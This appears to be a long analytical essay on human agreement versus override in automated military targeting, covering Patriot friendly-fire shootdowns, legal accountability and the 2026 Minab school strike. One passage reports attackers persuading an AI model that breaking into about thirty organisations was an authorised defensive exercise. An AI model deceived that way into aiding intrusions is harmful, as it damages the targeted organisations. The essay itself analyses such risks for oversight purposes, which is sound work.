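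In the earlier supply plan example, the software issues a fuel forecast at 06:00 that is 10,000 litres too low, and the convoy leaves at 18:00. The staff compares forecasts with the battalion's reports at noon. It then needs an hour to find the error, half an hour to get a decision from the logistics chief, and two hours to change the order and load more fuel, which leaves two and a half hours to spare. The six hours before the staff notices the problem make up almost two thirds of the total, so a second check at 09:00 would help much more than a faster network. If the staff compared the figures only once a day, at 05:00, it would notice the problem eleven hours after the convoy had left.

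### How a Patriot battery fires

The best-documented failures of human control over a fast system in a land force involve the Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system. A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station. In 2003 the station was a van in which two people ran engagements. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who had worked on the system since the late 1970s, describes its two firing modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only after an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. An operator can also abort a missile in flight.

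The logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, among friendly aircraft and other traffic, where a computer can more easily mistake one thing for another. Hawley's early studies supported the view that automatic fire was unsuitable against aircraft, and the Army's first guidance told units not to use it. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to automatic against Iraqi Scud missiles because people could not act quickly enough to take part in every step of an engagement. The Army was pleased with the result and, according to Hawley, began to trust the mode more than it should have.

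American Patriot units engaged targets eleven times during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Nine of these engagements were against ballistic missiles. In the other two, the units shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen.

### The Tornado

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles. *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Ministry of Defence's summary of the RAF board of inquiry, reports that a symbol on the crew's radar display indicated that they were under direct attack from an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery sent the coded signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but got no reply. Every classification criterion was met, and the crew launched a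 missile, which killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

The board found several reasons for the mistake. Patriot's computer used very broad criteria based on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the Tornado's flight path met those criteria as it began its descent. The aircraft's identification equipment had a fault that its crew did not know about, most likely in its power supply. The battery could have checked for a simpler, unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used, but nobody had loaded the codes.

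The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and had no wider picture of the aircraft around them. When the board calls the battery "autonomous", it means that the battery was working apart from its headquarters, not that it fired by itself.

According to the Ministry of Defence, the crew had about one minute to decide. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) puts the time at less than 10 seconds. The two figures may be measured from different moments, such as the first appearance of the track and its classification as a missile. The Ministry's figure deserves more weight because its board had witness statements and the aircraft's data recorder. The difference matters because a minute is enough for a clear case in the table above, while 10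 seconds is too short for any case there.

The board concluded that if the crew had delayed firing, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, so they did not need to identify it themselves. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and the rules let them fire in self-defence. FlightGlobal reports that the same battery had successfully engaged a ballistic missile the day before, which probably made them less inclined to wait. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command also investigated, concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, and found no negligence.

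It is unclear whether the crew approved this launch or failed to stop it. The British summary says that the crew launched the missile and discusses how long they had to decide whether to engage, which fits semi-automatic fire. Some other accounts suggest automatic fire. Bertuccelli notes that people believed both shootdowns had happened in automatic mode. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Defense Secretary, called Patriot's operating protocol in the war "largely automatic" without separating the two cases. Hawley blames the Army's reliance on automatic mode for both shootdowns but does not say which mode this battery was in.

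The British account is the most specific and the closest to the witnesses, so the crew probably did approve the launch. A battery could also have been in automatic mode for one kind of target and not for another. Hawley, describing the next shootdown, refers to a "tactical ballistic missile automatic mode", which suggests that crews could set the mode by type of target.

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second check before any launch, so units put their launchers on standby and left the system in automatic mode. The system could still track and classify targets, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

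On 2 April 2003, Lieutenant Nathan White of the US Navy was flying his F/A-18 back to the carrier *Kitty Hawk*. Patriot displays showed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. Investigators later attributed the false track to electromagnetic interference with the radar. The tactical director at the battalion's control post gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley writes that the director only wanted to prepare to engage. The director either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode, in which a ready launcher with a target fires. The first available launcher fired. Near the expected interception point, the Patriot missile turned on its seeker to look for the ballistic missile and detected White's aircraft instead.

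Hawley does not give a time for this decision, but the flight time of the supposed missile sets an upper limit. Bertuccelli lists three to four minutes for Iraq's Al Samoud missile and six to seven for the longer-range Al Hussein, and part of that time would have passed before a track appeared. The crews could still have aborted after the launch. An Army board thought that the tactical director had enough evidence to abort and recommended a reprimand. Hawley considers that unfair and an example of hindsight bias. He doubts that the launch crew knew they had hit an F/A-18, since they had shot at what the system displayed as a missile.

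Official findings on the crews' conduct are hard to reconcile. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* cites a Central Command summary that found two batteries had mistaken the aircraft for a missile and soldiers had violated standard launch procedures. The summary did not specify which procedures. Hawley maintains that the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) quotes a Central Command spokeswoman as saying that no disciplinary action was warranted. Soldiers may have broken a written procedure while following their training, but outsiders cannot tell without the details.

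### One launch that a crew approved and one that nobody stopped

On this reading, an agreement design failed in the first shootdown and an override design failed in the second. Two cases can't show which design fails more often, but they show how each can fail.

The battery crew that fired on the Tornado could have withheld agreement, and withholding it a little longer would probably have been enough. But they had no good reason to, because almost everything they could see came from the same system that had misclassified the aircraft. McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, an MIT thesis, points out that the battery's only source of identification, the encrypted reply, failed. Automatic fire would probably have had the same result, or had it sooner.

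The default mattered more for the F/A-18. If the batteries had been in semi-automatic mode, the order to bring launchers to ready would not have fired anything, and someone would have had to authorise the engagement separately. That person might still have approved it, especially because two batteries were displaying a missile. This would have looked like independent confirmation, although the same interference may have fooled both radars. But a misunderstanding about the order would not have been enough to kill White. Keeping the launchers on standby was an attempt to require human agreement before an automatic system could fire, and it worked only as long as everyone remembered that bringing them to ready would allow the system to fire.

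Both crews also worked where friendly aircraft far outnumbered enemy missiles, so even very rare errors could make up a large share of the system's warnings. The Defense Science Board counted 41,000 coalition aircraft sorties and nine missile engagements, a ratio of friendly to enemy objects of more than 4,000 to one. It estimated that Patriot units might have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If the software had misread two of two million such observations badly enough to lead to a launch, it would have been right about friendly aircraft 99.9999% of the time. Yet of its eleven engagements, nine would have been against missiles and two, or 18%, against friendly aircraft. A crew that knows only the 99.9999% figure will trust a warning that is wrong almost one time in five.

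The Army wanted speed because a crew that waited for certainty every time might have let a missile through. Crews fired on all nine ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas, and none of the missiles caused damage or casualties.

### What watching does to attention and skill

In 2004, Major General Michael Vane, then head of the Army's air defence branch, asked for help with a question about vigilance. He described the crew's job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley, whose laboratory took up the question, thinks people are very poor at this kind of work. Staying alert while nothing happens is mentally demanding, and it gets harder when the software keeps being right. Automation also gives operators more components to monitor while leaving them less to do.

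People who have only been watching notice problems later and take longer to act. In the time condition, long monitoring therefore lengthens noticing and understanding, even though the screen is the same. If boredom increases noticing from 5 seconds to 20 and understanding from 10 seconds to 35, the clear air-defence case goes from 22 seconds to 62, and the crew misses a deadline it could have met on the first day.

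Operators' skills decline more slowly. Operators who seldom control an engagement themselves get worse at it, just as airline pilots who rely heavily on automated flight controls get worse at flying. Hawley argues that automation often increases the need for training, because an operator who steps in has to understand both the air battle and the reasons for the software's behaviour. Simulators are of limited help because it is hard to train for extreme situations, which are the ones that call for a skilled human. Yet after 1991, the Army reduced both the training and the experience of its crews. In Hawley's view, an automated system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automatic, whatever mode it is in.

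Boredom does not explain the Tornado shootdown very well, because the crew that fired had engaged a real missile a day earlier, noticed the new track at once and acted within the time available. But they had no reason to doubt the display and no practice in doubting it. The board found that their training had not focused on recognising false alarms. Hawley reports that the Army's own board criticised training based on "rote drills" and concluded that the system was too lethal for crews trained to such a limited standard. Vane's complaint about vigilance also included his crews' "absolute trust in automation".

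Hawley has an interest in this account because he warned the Army against automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper. But the British board and the Defense Science Board, which had no earlier warnings of their own to defend, separately reached similar conclusions about trust in the software.

### What the Army changed

The quickest and most drastic change came after the F/A-18 shootdown, when the Air Force took away Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence, unless an Air Force controller specifically approved the shot. This required agreement from someone outside the battery who had a wider view of the sky. Hawley thinks the rule effectively removed Patriot from combat, because there is often too little time to request approval when a ballistic missile is incoming. Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to intercept, so the rule was never tested against one. Similar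 restrictions were still in force when Hawley wrote in 2017.

A later design change replaced the improvised standby arrangement. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011), also by Hawley, describes a setting called Weapon Safe that requires operators to consent explicitly to each engagement. The launchers can stay ready without firing automatically, so an order to prepare them can't by itself cause them to fire.

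The Army also tried giving the decision to more people. Its new fire coordination centre, placed in the battalion command post, was modelled on the combat information centre of a Navy cruiser and was supposed to provide a fuller picture than a van with two people inside. Hawley reports that in a 2006 test, friendly-fire incidents and the conditions that lead to them, such as lost tracks and broken network links, were still "all-too-frequent". The crews had not reached their training objectives before the test, so the result doesn't show whether the new centre would help a well-prepared unit.

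The content of training changed more than its length. Instructors added scenarios like the 2003 shootdowns and taught crews to question the system's classifications. The Defense Science Board had called for more operator involvement and control, and the fuller, mostly secret version of its report recommended training on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises". Units could buy better training equipment, according to Armed Forces Journal, but the Army did little to restructure its teaching around repeated practice on hard cases with expert feedback. It also kept moving people to new jobs before they became proficient, which takes several years. In 2017 Hawley still saw errors like those of 2003 when tests departed from the script.

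Trained crews elsewhere have made similar mistakes since. In December 2024 the US cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea after facing a volley of Houthi drones and missiles. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes the shootdown to many problems, some of them systemic.

### The authority gap

Patriot fires only a few missiles in a war, but newer software could take many more actions. In a 2026 essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Burak Oktenli, who studies the governance of autonomous systems, argues that supervision then becomes a formality. US policy calls for human judgement, but nothing in the system ensures that anyone exercises it before an action is complete. If a system acts by default and finishes before anyone can intervene, he writes, the action was "in practice, taken without authority", though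 the commander still has to live with the consequences.

He also argues that a series of permissible steps can add up to a harmful result, so a check on each step can miss the harm. He adds that an adversary may be able to persuade a system to drop its own restraints, and cites a cyberattack disclosed in November 2025 in which attackers persuaded an AI model that breaking into about thirty organisations was an authorised defensive exercise.

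If a system takes $r$ actions a second and the whole human response takes $T$ seconds, the system completes about $rT$ actions before a stop takes effect. Oktenli imagines an agent making hundreds of small decisions a minute. At 300 a minute, or five a second, an operator who needs 22 seconds stops it after 110 actions. Her override succeeds, but she still has to review those actions and perhaps undo them.

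Setting limits beforehand also authorises what happens within them, so "without authority" goes too far. In *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano (2026) describe authority as moving to earlier stages, into design, programming and the decision to use the system, and they worry that it becomes diffuse as it moves. In the Tornado case, the crew had full authority to fire under rules their superiors had approved. They lacked a good chance to find out that the target was friendly, and a tighter chain of authority would not have given them one.

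### Limits, holds and automatic stops

Oktenli answers most of his own argument. He wants a mechanism outside the AI model to determine whether an action is permitted, so that nobody can persuade the system to drop its restrictions. Before a high-stakes action, the system should wait for a set time and abort if authorisation has not arrived. Low-stakes, reversible actions, such as collecting more sensor data, could go ahead without human approval.

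The waiting period solves the timing problem only by replacing override with agreement for the most important actions, much as Weapon Safe does. This suits striking a building better than intercepting a missile, where a miss may lead to deaths on one's own side.

Short veto windows make sense only where checks are also short. For longer checks, a designer who wants to keep action as the default can make the window longer than the slowest reasonable check. In the fires cell, a five-minute check might call for a ten-minute window. Every order would then wait ten minutes unless the operator could release it early, while a cell that required her agreement could fire as soon as she finished checking. A veto window long enough to be safe can therefore make an override design slower than an agreement design, even though speed is the usual reason for choosing override.

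Limits set beforehand don't require anyone to react. After the Patriot shootdowns, the Defense Science Board recommended safe return corridors for friendly aircraft, and the British board thought the classification criteria should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq actually had. Either measure might have saved the Tornado without any change in the crew's behaviour. With a cap that made Oktenli's fast agent stop for confirmation after every ten actions, a 22-second response would leave at most ten actions to review instead of 110. Someone could also review the whole sequence at each stop.

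Such limits depend on accurate information. A mechanism outside the model that allowed fire on anti-radiation missiles and forbade fire on aircraft would have allowed the launch against the Tornado, because the system had labelled the aircraft a missile. Moving the check outside the model protects it from manipulation, but it can still rely on the same wrong label. Oktenli partly allows for this by having the system hand over to a human when trust in its inputs drops, which requires someone to decide in advance what counts as a drop. In the Tornado's case, the missing codes and the missing data link would have been good triggers, since the battery's own equipment could have detected both.

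An automatic stop triggered by the missing link would have saved the Tornado, but it would presumably also have kept the battery from engaging the ballistic missile the day before. A narrower stop could have blocked only shots at supposed anti-radiation missiles while the codes were missing, so that the battery could still engage ballistic missiles. With that stop in place, the crew could not have defended itself against a real anti-radiation missile.

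## Who answers for a wrong decision under each design?

After a wrongful strike, prosecutors can charge the people involved, the armed forces can discipline them, a court can convict their commander for failing to prevent or punish their crimes, and other governments can hold the state responsible. Each requires proof of different things, so a strike can put a state in breach of the law of war without making anyone a criminal. The choice between agreement and override matters mainly for individuals, because it determines what each person did and how much anyone can prove about it later.

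### What each kind of accountability requires

| | Knowledge | Control | Causation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal liability for a war crime | Usually intent; some courts accept recklessness | A part in the attack, such as ordering it | The person's act contributed to the attack, or the person failed in a duty to prevent it |
| Command responsibility | The commander knew, or should have known, of subordinates' crimes | Effective command of those subordinates | The crimes resulted from the commander's failure to control them properly |
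| Military discipline | Neglect is often enough | A duty that the person was able to perform | Often no harm is necessary |
| Responsibility of the state | No general requirement | The people involved acted as part of its forces | Their conduct breached one of the state's obligations |

The Rome Statute (1998), the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians. As a rule, the accused must have meant to attack them and known they were civilians. The charge usually fails if the accused made an honest mistake about the target, however careless. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied a wider standard in the case of General Stanislav Galić, whose troops attacked civilians in Sarajevo. It held that recklessness is enough, so someone who is aware of a serious risk that a target is civilian and fires anyway could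 be guilty.

Command responsibility under Article 28 of the Rome Statute applies to commanders who knew, or should have known in the circumstances, that forces under their effective control were committing or about to commit crimes, and who failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. Lawyers disagree about how closely that failure must be connected to the crimes, since failing to punish a crime can't have caused it. More importantly for AI, Article 28 requires a crime by a subordinate, and software can't commit one. If the operator in the brigade fires cell makes an honest mistake, that isn't a crime, so Article 28 does not apply to the brigade commander, however badly he or she ran the cell. US doctrine makes commanders responsible whatever automated tool they use, but this is a broader and weaker responsibility to their superiors for what their units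 do.

Military discipline also covers conduct that is not a war crime. Under US military law, simple neglect can be dereliction of duty, and superiors can reprimand people or remove them from their posts without a trial. In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed at least 42 people. About a minute before firing, the crew sent the target's coordinates to its headquarters. According to General John Campbell, then commander of US forces in Afghanistan, the headquarters had the hospital on its no-strike list but did not notice the match. The military disciplined 16 people but charged nobody with a crime, and it concluded that the strike was not a war crime because nobody had meant to hit a hospital. The headquarters had the information and authority to stop the attack but did not act, much like an operator who lets a timer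 run out.

A state answers for what its armed forces do, under a rule that goes back at least to the Hague Convention of 1907, to which the United States is a party. Nobody has to find a guilty individual first. It makes little difference whether an operator agreed or a timer expired, because the state fielded the system either way. But careful staff can make a tragic error without putting the state in breach of the law, because the duty to verify targets requires only what is feasible. Victims also rarely have a court that can order a foreign state to pay. In 1996, eight years after the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million for the Iranians who died, without accepting legal liability.

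### One wrongful strike, investigated twice

Suppose the fires cell shells the farm trailer with the drainpipe and kills three farm workers. Under the agreement design, the log contains the operator's name and the time she agreed, four seconds after the nomination appeared, with eleven more waiting. A prosecutor could hardly prove intent, because she thought the trailer was a howitzer. Recklessness is less clear. If she knew that one nomination in ten was wrong and chose not to look at the video, she was arguably aware of a serious risk. But if the cell gave her only a labeled still picture and a few seconds to answer, she could not have reduced the risk except by refusing everything. A disciplinary board could fairly find neglect only if she had the time and the means to check.

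Under the override design, nobody agreed to fire on the trailer, so investigators have to find out why the operator did not stop the order. She may have been checking another nomination and never seen this one. She may have seen it and mistaken the drainpipe for a gun. Or she may have recognised the drainpipe and let the timer run, which could be a serious crime if her post gave her a duty to intervene, although the Rome Statute has no general rule on crimes by omission. In each case the only trace is an expired timer, so an override design with poor records can let an operator who deserves punishment escape it and can leave an innocent one under suspicion.

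Under the override design, no one approved the target, so investigators have to look at whoever set the sixty-second limit, fielded a model with that error rate and assigned one operator to a post that needed two. Those people had weeks to take advice, while the operator had a minute. People made similar choices under the agreement design, but investigators can easily stop at the operator there because she clicked to approve the target.

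### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, describes how blame for a failure in an automated system tends to fall on the nearest human, such as this operator, even if that person had little control over what the system did. The title refers to the part of a car that takes the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's version, the human takes the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where an indicator light led operators to believe that a valve had closed when it was stuck open.

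Agreement designs make it easier than override designs to blame a person for a failure they had little control over, because a named person said yes. A headquarters could even add an approval step just to have someone to blame, without giving the approver any means of checking. But people who only supervise can also be blamed this way. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director in the Patriot shootdown of the F/A-18, who had never meant to order a launch.

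Elish's idea explains where blame tends to land, but it can't show that a particular operator was blameless, because some operators are careless. Comparing the operator with her colleagues would help. If other reviewers with the same screen and queue catch six in ten wrong nominations and she catches none, she should have to explain the difference. If nobody in the cell ever catches any, the fault probably lies with the cell rather than with her.

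### Holding designers and authorisers to account

Michael Santoro, who teaches management at Santa Clara University, wants to move most of the responsibility away from the operator. His essay *Designing Lethal Decisions*, published by the Modern War Institute, starts from the premise that any targeting system, human or automated, has to trade missed threats against harm to civilians. That balance is a matter of policy, and he thinks an army should set it beforehand, through doctrine and rules of engagement, because operators under pressure will not set it consistently. He also argues that an operator who has no more information than the system, and less time, can't reliably correct it.

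Santoro gives the example of a report that links an unspecified threat to a white van. Soldiers who see a white van look for clues in how it moves and how close it is to known threats. He argues that if such clues are regular enough to guide a person, a developer can build them into a model, and if they are not, a stressed soldier's hunch is a poor basis for killing anyone. He would still keep people at the front, but to monitor the whole system for signs of drift instead of approving or vetoing single targets.

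He points out that armed forces already distinguish between mistake, negligence and intentional wrongdoing, and he would apply the same distinctions to everyone who designs, buys, tests or authorises a system. An engineer who followed the protocols in good faith would be less accountable than one who ignored a known failure.

The earlier fires-cell figures support his view of which choice is important. Under the override default, the cell fired on two wrong targets a day, or 60 over 30 days. Suppose one wrong target in ten has civilians beside it. The chance that none of the 60 does is $0.9^{60}$, or about 0.2%. A commander who knows these figures when authorising the system can be almost certain that it will endanger civilians by mistake within a month, although nobody could predict which strike will do so.

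That does not make the commander a war criminal. Artillery commanders have always known that some shells will go astray, and each strike here is aimed at what the cell takes to be a gun. But the commander could have avoided these errors by requiring agreement, although the cell would then have missed 18 guns a day. A board can judge whether the commander's choice was reasonable, provided that the authorisation records the settings, the expected errors and the name of the person who accepted them. Advance authorisation of this kind is a better basis for accountability than a click after four seconds, because the person had time to think and could have said no.

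Parts of Santoro's argument are weaker. His white van example leaves out cases where a person knows something the model hasn't been given, such as a phone call from the village saying that a farmer is moving pipes. He limits his claim to operators who have no more information than the system, so a headquarters could just as well respond by giving operators more information. His monitors also would not have helped the three farm workers, because a single bad strike does not look like drift.

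He is also too optimistic in believing that the legal frameworks for grading responsibility already exist. US military law does not normally cover an engineer in a contractor's office. Civil suits are also difficult, because in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) the US Supreme Court shielded military suppliers from many claims over design defects if the government had approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the supplier had warned of dangers known to it but not to the government. A contract can fill part of this gap by requiring the supplier to disclose known failures and to pay if it conceals them.

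### Meaningful human command

Santoro spreads accountability along a chain, whereas meaningful human command concentrates it in the commander. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) propose it as a replacement for "meaningful human control", a standard from the debate on autonomous weapons. They object that control assumes machines with little autonomy and people who micromanage them. They draw on Australian military doctrine, which treats control as authority over part of what subordinates do. Command is wider, since a commander has responsibility, authority and accountability, and also makes decisions and leads.

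The model is mission command. In the fires cell, the brigade commander would not need to agree to each target but would stay accountable for all of them, as for the acts of a trusted lieutenant. Hepworth and colleagues do not claim that software can simply take the lieutenant's place. When they compare machines with the principles of mission command, they answer "Yes and No" for several principles, because the answer depends on the machine's role and the situation.

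The comparison with a lieutenant is most doubtful on accountability. A lieutenant who ignores the commander's intent can face a court martial, so the two share responsibility. Software can't be held responsible, so either the commander takes all the responsibility or some of it falls on no one. The Australian doctrine also says that trust depends on competence in the task at hand. A commander who has never seen how the model performs on farmland has no basis for trusting it there. Holding that commander accountable is fair only if someone supplied the test results and the commander was free to refuse the system. Otherwise the brigade commander replaces the operator as the crumple zone, taking the blame for failures they had little power to prevent.

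### When responsibility is spread over many people

When many officials contribute to a decision, it becomes hard to hold any one of them responsible for it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this "the problem of many hands" in 1980. It is the most serious objection to Santoro's chain, because ten people who each made a small mistake might each get a note in their file while no one answers for three deaths.

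The objection is weaker on causation than it looks. Suppose an engineer, a procurement officer, the brigade commander and the operator could each have prevented the strike on the trailer. Then each person's failure to do so was a cause of the workers' deaths, and it doesn't count as only a quarter of a cause because three other people also failed.

Knowledge is harder to attribute to one person, because it is divided among several. The engineer knew the model confused pipes with gun barrels. The procurement officer knew the tests had left out farmland. The commander knew the post had one operator but needed two, and the operator knew she had not looked at the video. Anyone with all four facts would have been reckless to let the cell fire, but nobody had them all, so a criminal court may find nobody guilty. A state can't easily use that excuse, because all four people worked for it or reported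 to it.

An army can reduce the problem by bringing the knowledge together before using the system. The engineer would have a duty to report known failures, and one named officer would have to sign for the list before switching the system on. Britain's JSP 936 partly achieves this by making senior officers answerable for responsible AI. Officers may sign without reading the list, but they would at least be responsible for that omission. Meaningful human command handles the problem of many hands better than Santoro's chain does, because it starts with a single accountable person, but it also depends more on this transfer of knowledge.

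### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran war, two US Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports that they killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media put the number of children killed at 168. Human Rights Watch (2026) called for a war crimes investigation a week later, when neither the United States nor Israel had claimed the attack. The United States had still not publicly accepted responsibility in September.

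The fullest account of what went wrong comes from anonymous officials involved in the Pentagon's own investigation. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* attributes the same account to Bloomberg, so the newspaper versions appear to be one piece of reporting and do not confirm each other. By this account, the school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound, and the main targeting database still classified the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Walls separated the school from the base by 2017, and a 2018 satellite image shows painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. An analyst noted changes to the site in 2019, but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main database.

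The Free Press Journal also cites a New York Times report that targeting staff used satellite images about seven years old, which did not show the school. This is hard to reconcile with the other dates, because images from early 2019 should have shown the walls and probably the playground. Perhaps the images were older than reported, or were too coarse, or showed the school but no one recognised it, and each explanation would put the fault with different people.

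Nobody has shown that AI chose the school. Staff entered the site into Maven with the wrong classification, along with other potential targets, and Maven's recommended targets for the first day included it. On this account, the error existed before Maven handled it and would also have appeared in a list on paper. Maven may still have contributed. The officials said that it cut work on target lists from hours to minutes, which also left less time for somebody to notice a football pitch. They also said that some staff at Central Command relied on Maven too much and expected it to flag stale information, though it is unclear why they expected that.

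Palantir told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to The Free Press Journal. The Los Angeles Times reports that Palantir built a feature after the strike to re-check the intelligence behind a target, and that a person familiar with the work said it had already caught some anomalies. This suggests the check was technically possible, but doesn't show that anyone had asked for it before February. If staff thought Maven was checking the data and Palantir thought staff were, each was relying on the other and nobody checked it.

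Even less is public about who approved the strike. The officials said the site went through the same multi-stage process as every target, which has traditionally included analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders. No public account names the people who approved the strike or describes what they saw or how long they looked. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators in the spring that "humans make decisions" and that AI was not making lethal ones. If so, Minab was a failure under an agreement design, and the agreement may have been worth little. In March, more than 120 House Democrats had asked him whether Maven identified the school as a target and whether a human verified it, according to *Question for Hegseth* (Common Dreams, 2026). The officials' account only partly answers the first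 question and barely addresses the second.

None of the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm reviewed the Minab site. Hegseth had cut those teams by about 90%, and Central Command's went from ten people to one. The review had become routine but was not mandatory, and the officials could not tell whether it would have raised concerns. Disciplining a targeting officer would not address the decision to cut the teams, which is a matter for Congress and voters.

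In September, the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran went further than the anonymous officials and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was an indiscriminate attack and a war crime. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* quotes its conclusion that the United States was "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object" and acted recklessly. The mission also said US forces relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, whereas the officials described an outdated classification of a building. These are different mistakes, but both could have happened.

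"Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply, and CNA's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026) notes that the mission can't bring criminal cases. The mission's finding also concerns the United States as a whole. A state can be aware of a risk through the combined knowledge of its staff, but to convict one person of recklessness, a prosecutor would have to show that this person knew of it. The analyst who noticed the changes in 2019 did not order the strike, and whoever ordered it may never have seen the note.

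PressTV's *US ignored intelligence warnings before triple-tap strike on Minab school* (2026) relays a CNN story that senior commanders bypassed database warnings about outdated intelligence on targets in Iran. PressTV is an Iranian state broadcaster, and its summary does not make clear whether any warning concerned the school. If one did, and a named officer dismissed it, recklessness would be much easier to prove. Even then, the International Criminal Court would probably have no role, because neither the United States nor Iran has joined it. It could act only if Iran accepted its jurisdiction or the UN Security Council, where the United States has a veto, referred the case.

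Congress has not filled the gap. On 16 September the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a House body that cannot pass legislation, held a hearing on military AI. In *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Oliverio (2026) reports that witnesses warned that human approval may not ensure control. The commission's notice for the hearing, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, two policy institutes and a university. None represented the Pentagon or Palantir, so the hearing could test arguments about approval but was unlikely to reveal who had approved this strike.

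The Pentagon's investigation began in March, and investigators have interviewed service members involved in the strike. Officials said in September that the report had been nearly complete for several months. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that Hegseth's advisers intended to delay its release, though a Pentagon official said the investigation was continuing. The report had apparently not appeared by early December. A provision in the House defence bill would give the Pentagon 30 days after completion to send the final report to the armed services committee. That deadline would have little effect while the Pentagon decides when the investigation is complete. Democrats plan broad investigations of the war when they take control of Congress in January, according to Yeni Şafak's *US Army major files whistleblower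 complaint over Iran strike that killed six*. A committee could then subpoena the underlying records.

On present evidence, state responsibility is the easiest kind to establish at Minab. The school operated openly, and anyone could buy the satellite images, so checking was feasible. Whoever should have updated the database or looked at newer images could be disciplined. Criminal liability depends on what individuals knew, and command responsibility would first require that a subordinate committed a crime.

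### The records an inquiry needs

Investigators can resolve cases like these only if the system kept the right records at the time. The two designs need somewhat different records, because under override investigators have to explain why someone did nothing.

| Record | Where agreement is required | Where people can only override |
|---|---|---|
| What the operator saw | The image, label, confidence and date of the intelligence on screen when she agreed | The same, and whether the nomination was on her screen at all before the timer ended |
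| For how long | Time from opening the nomination to agreeing, and how many others were waiting | Length of the timer, time on screen, and what else she was working on |
| What people rejected | Rejections, reasons, and nominations that nobody answered | Stops, holds and changes to the plan, including those that came too late |
| What the software left out | Threshold, filter rules and a sample of what they removed | The same |
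| Which software ran | Model version, settings and prompts | The same, and whether the operator's link was working |
| Who set the limits | Names and dates for the threshold, target types and area | The same, and who chose the timer and the number of operators |

*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) proposes an audit log that overlaps with this list, covering the choice and version of the model, prompts, rules triggered, human interventions and outcomes. The paper is conceptual and mainly addresses the risk that a commercial supplier could gain influence over military decisions. That risk applies to inquiries too. If a supplier updates its model and the army has not kept the old version, investigators can't rerun the nomination to find out whether the software would repeat its mistake. Some of the system's behaviour may also be visible only to the supplier.

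Records take up too little storage to justify leaving them out. At 50 megabytes per nomination, enough for several images and a short clip, 1,000 nominations a day take up 50 gigabytes, less than many laptops can hold. Commanders' reluctance is the more likely obstacle, since a commander with a log of known errors can no longer claim ignorance of them. An army could counter this reluctance by treating a missing record as neglect in itself and by keeping a copy of the records outside the chain of command.

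Incomplete records can be worse for the operator than none. A log that shows only her name and a four-second decision makes her look careless. If it also shows that eleven more nominations were waiting and which officer set the pace, a board can judge both people. For Minab, the most useful records would be the date of the images the approvers saw and a list of any warnings about the site, with the names of those who dismissed them.

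## Which decisions should need agreement, and which only a power to stop them?

Few of the organisations and writers in this debate want the same design for every output. They disagree about which outputs should need a person's agreement and which only a power to stop them, and about whether a decision to kill needs that agreement however accurate the software becomes.

### What the humanitarian organisations ask for

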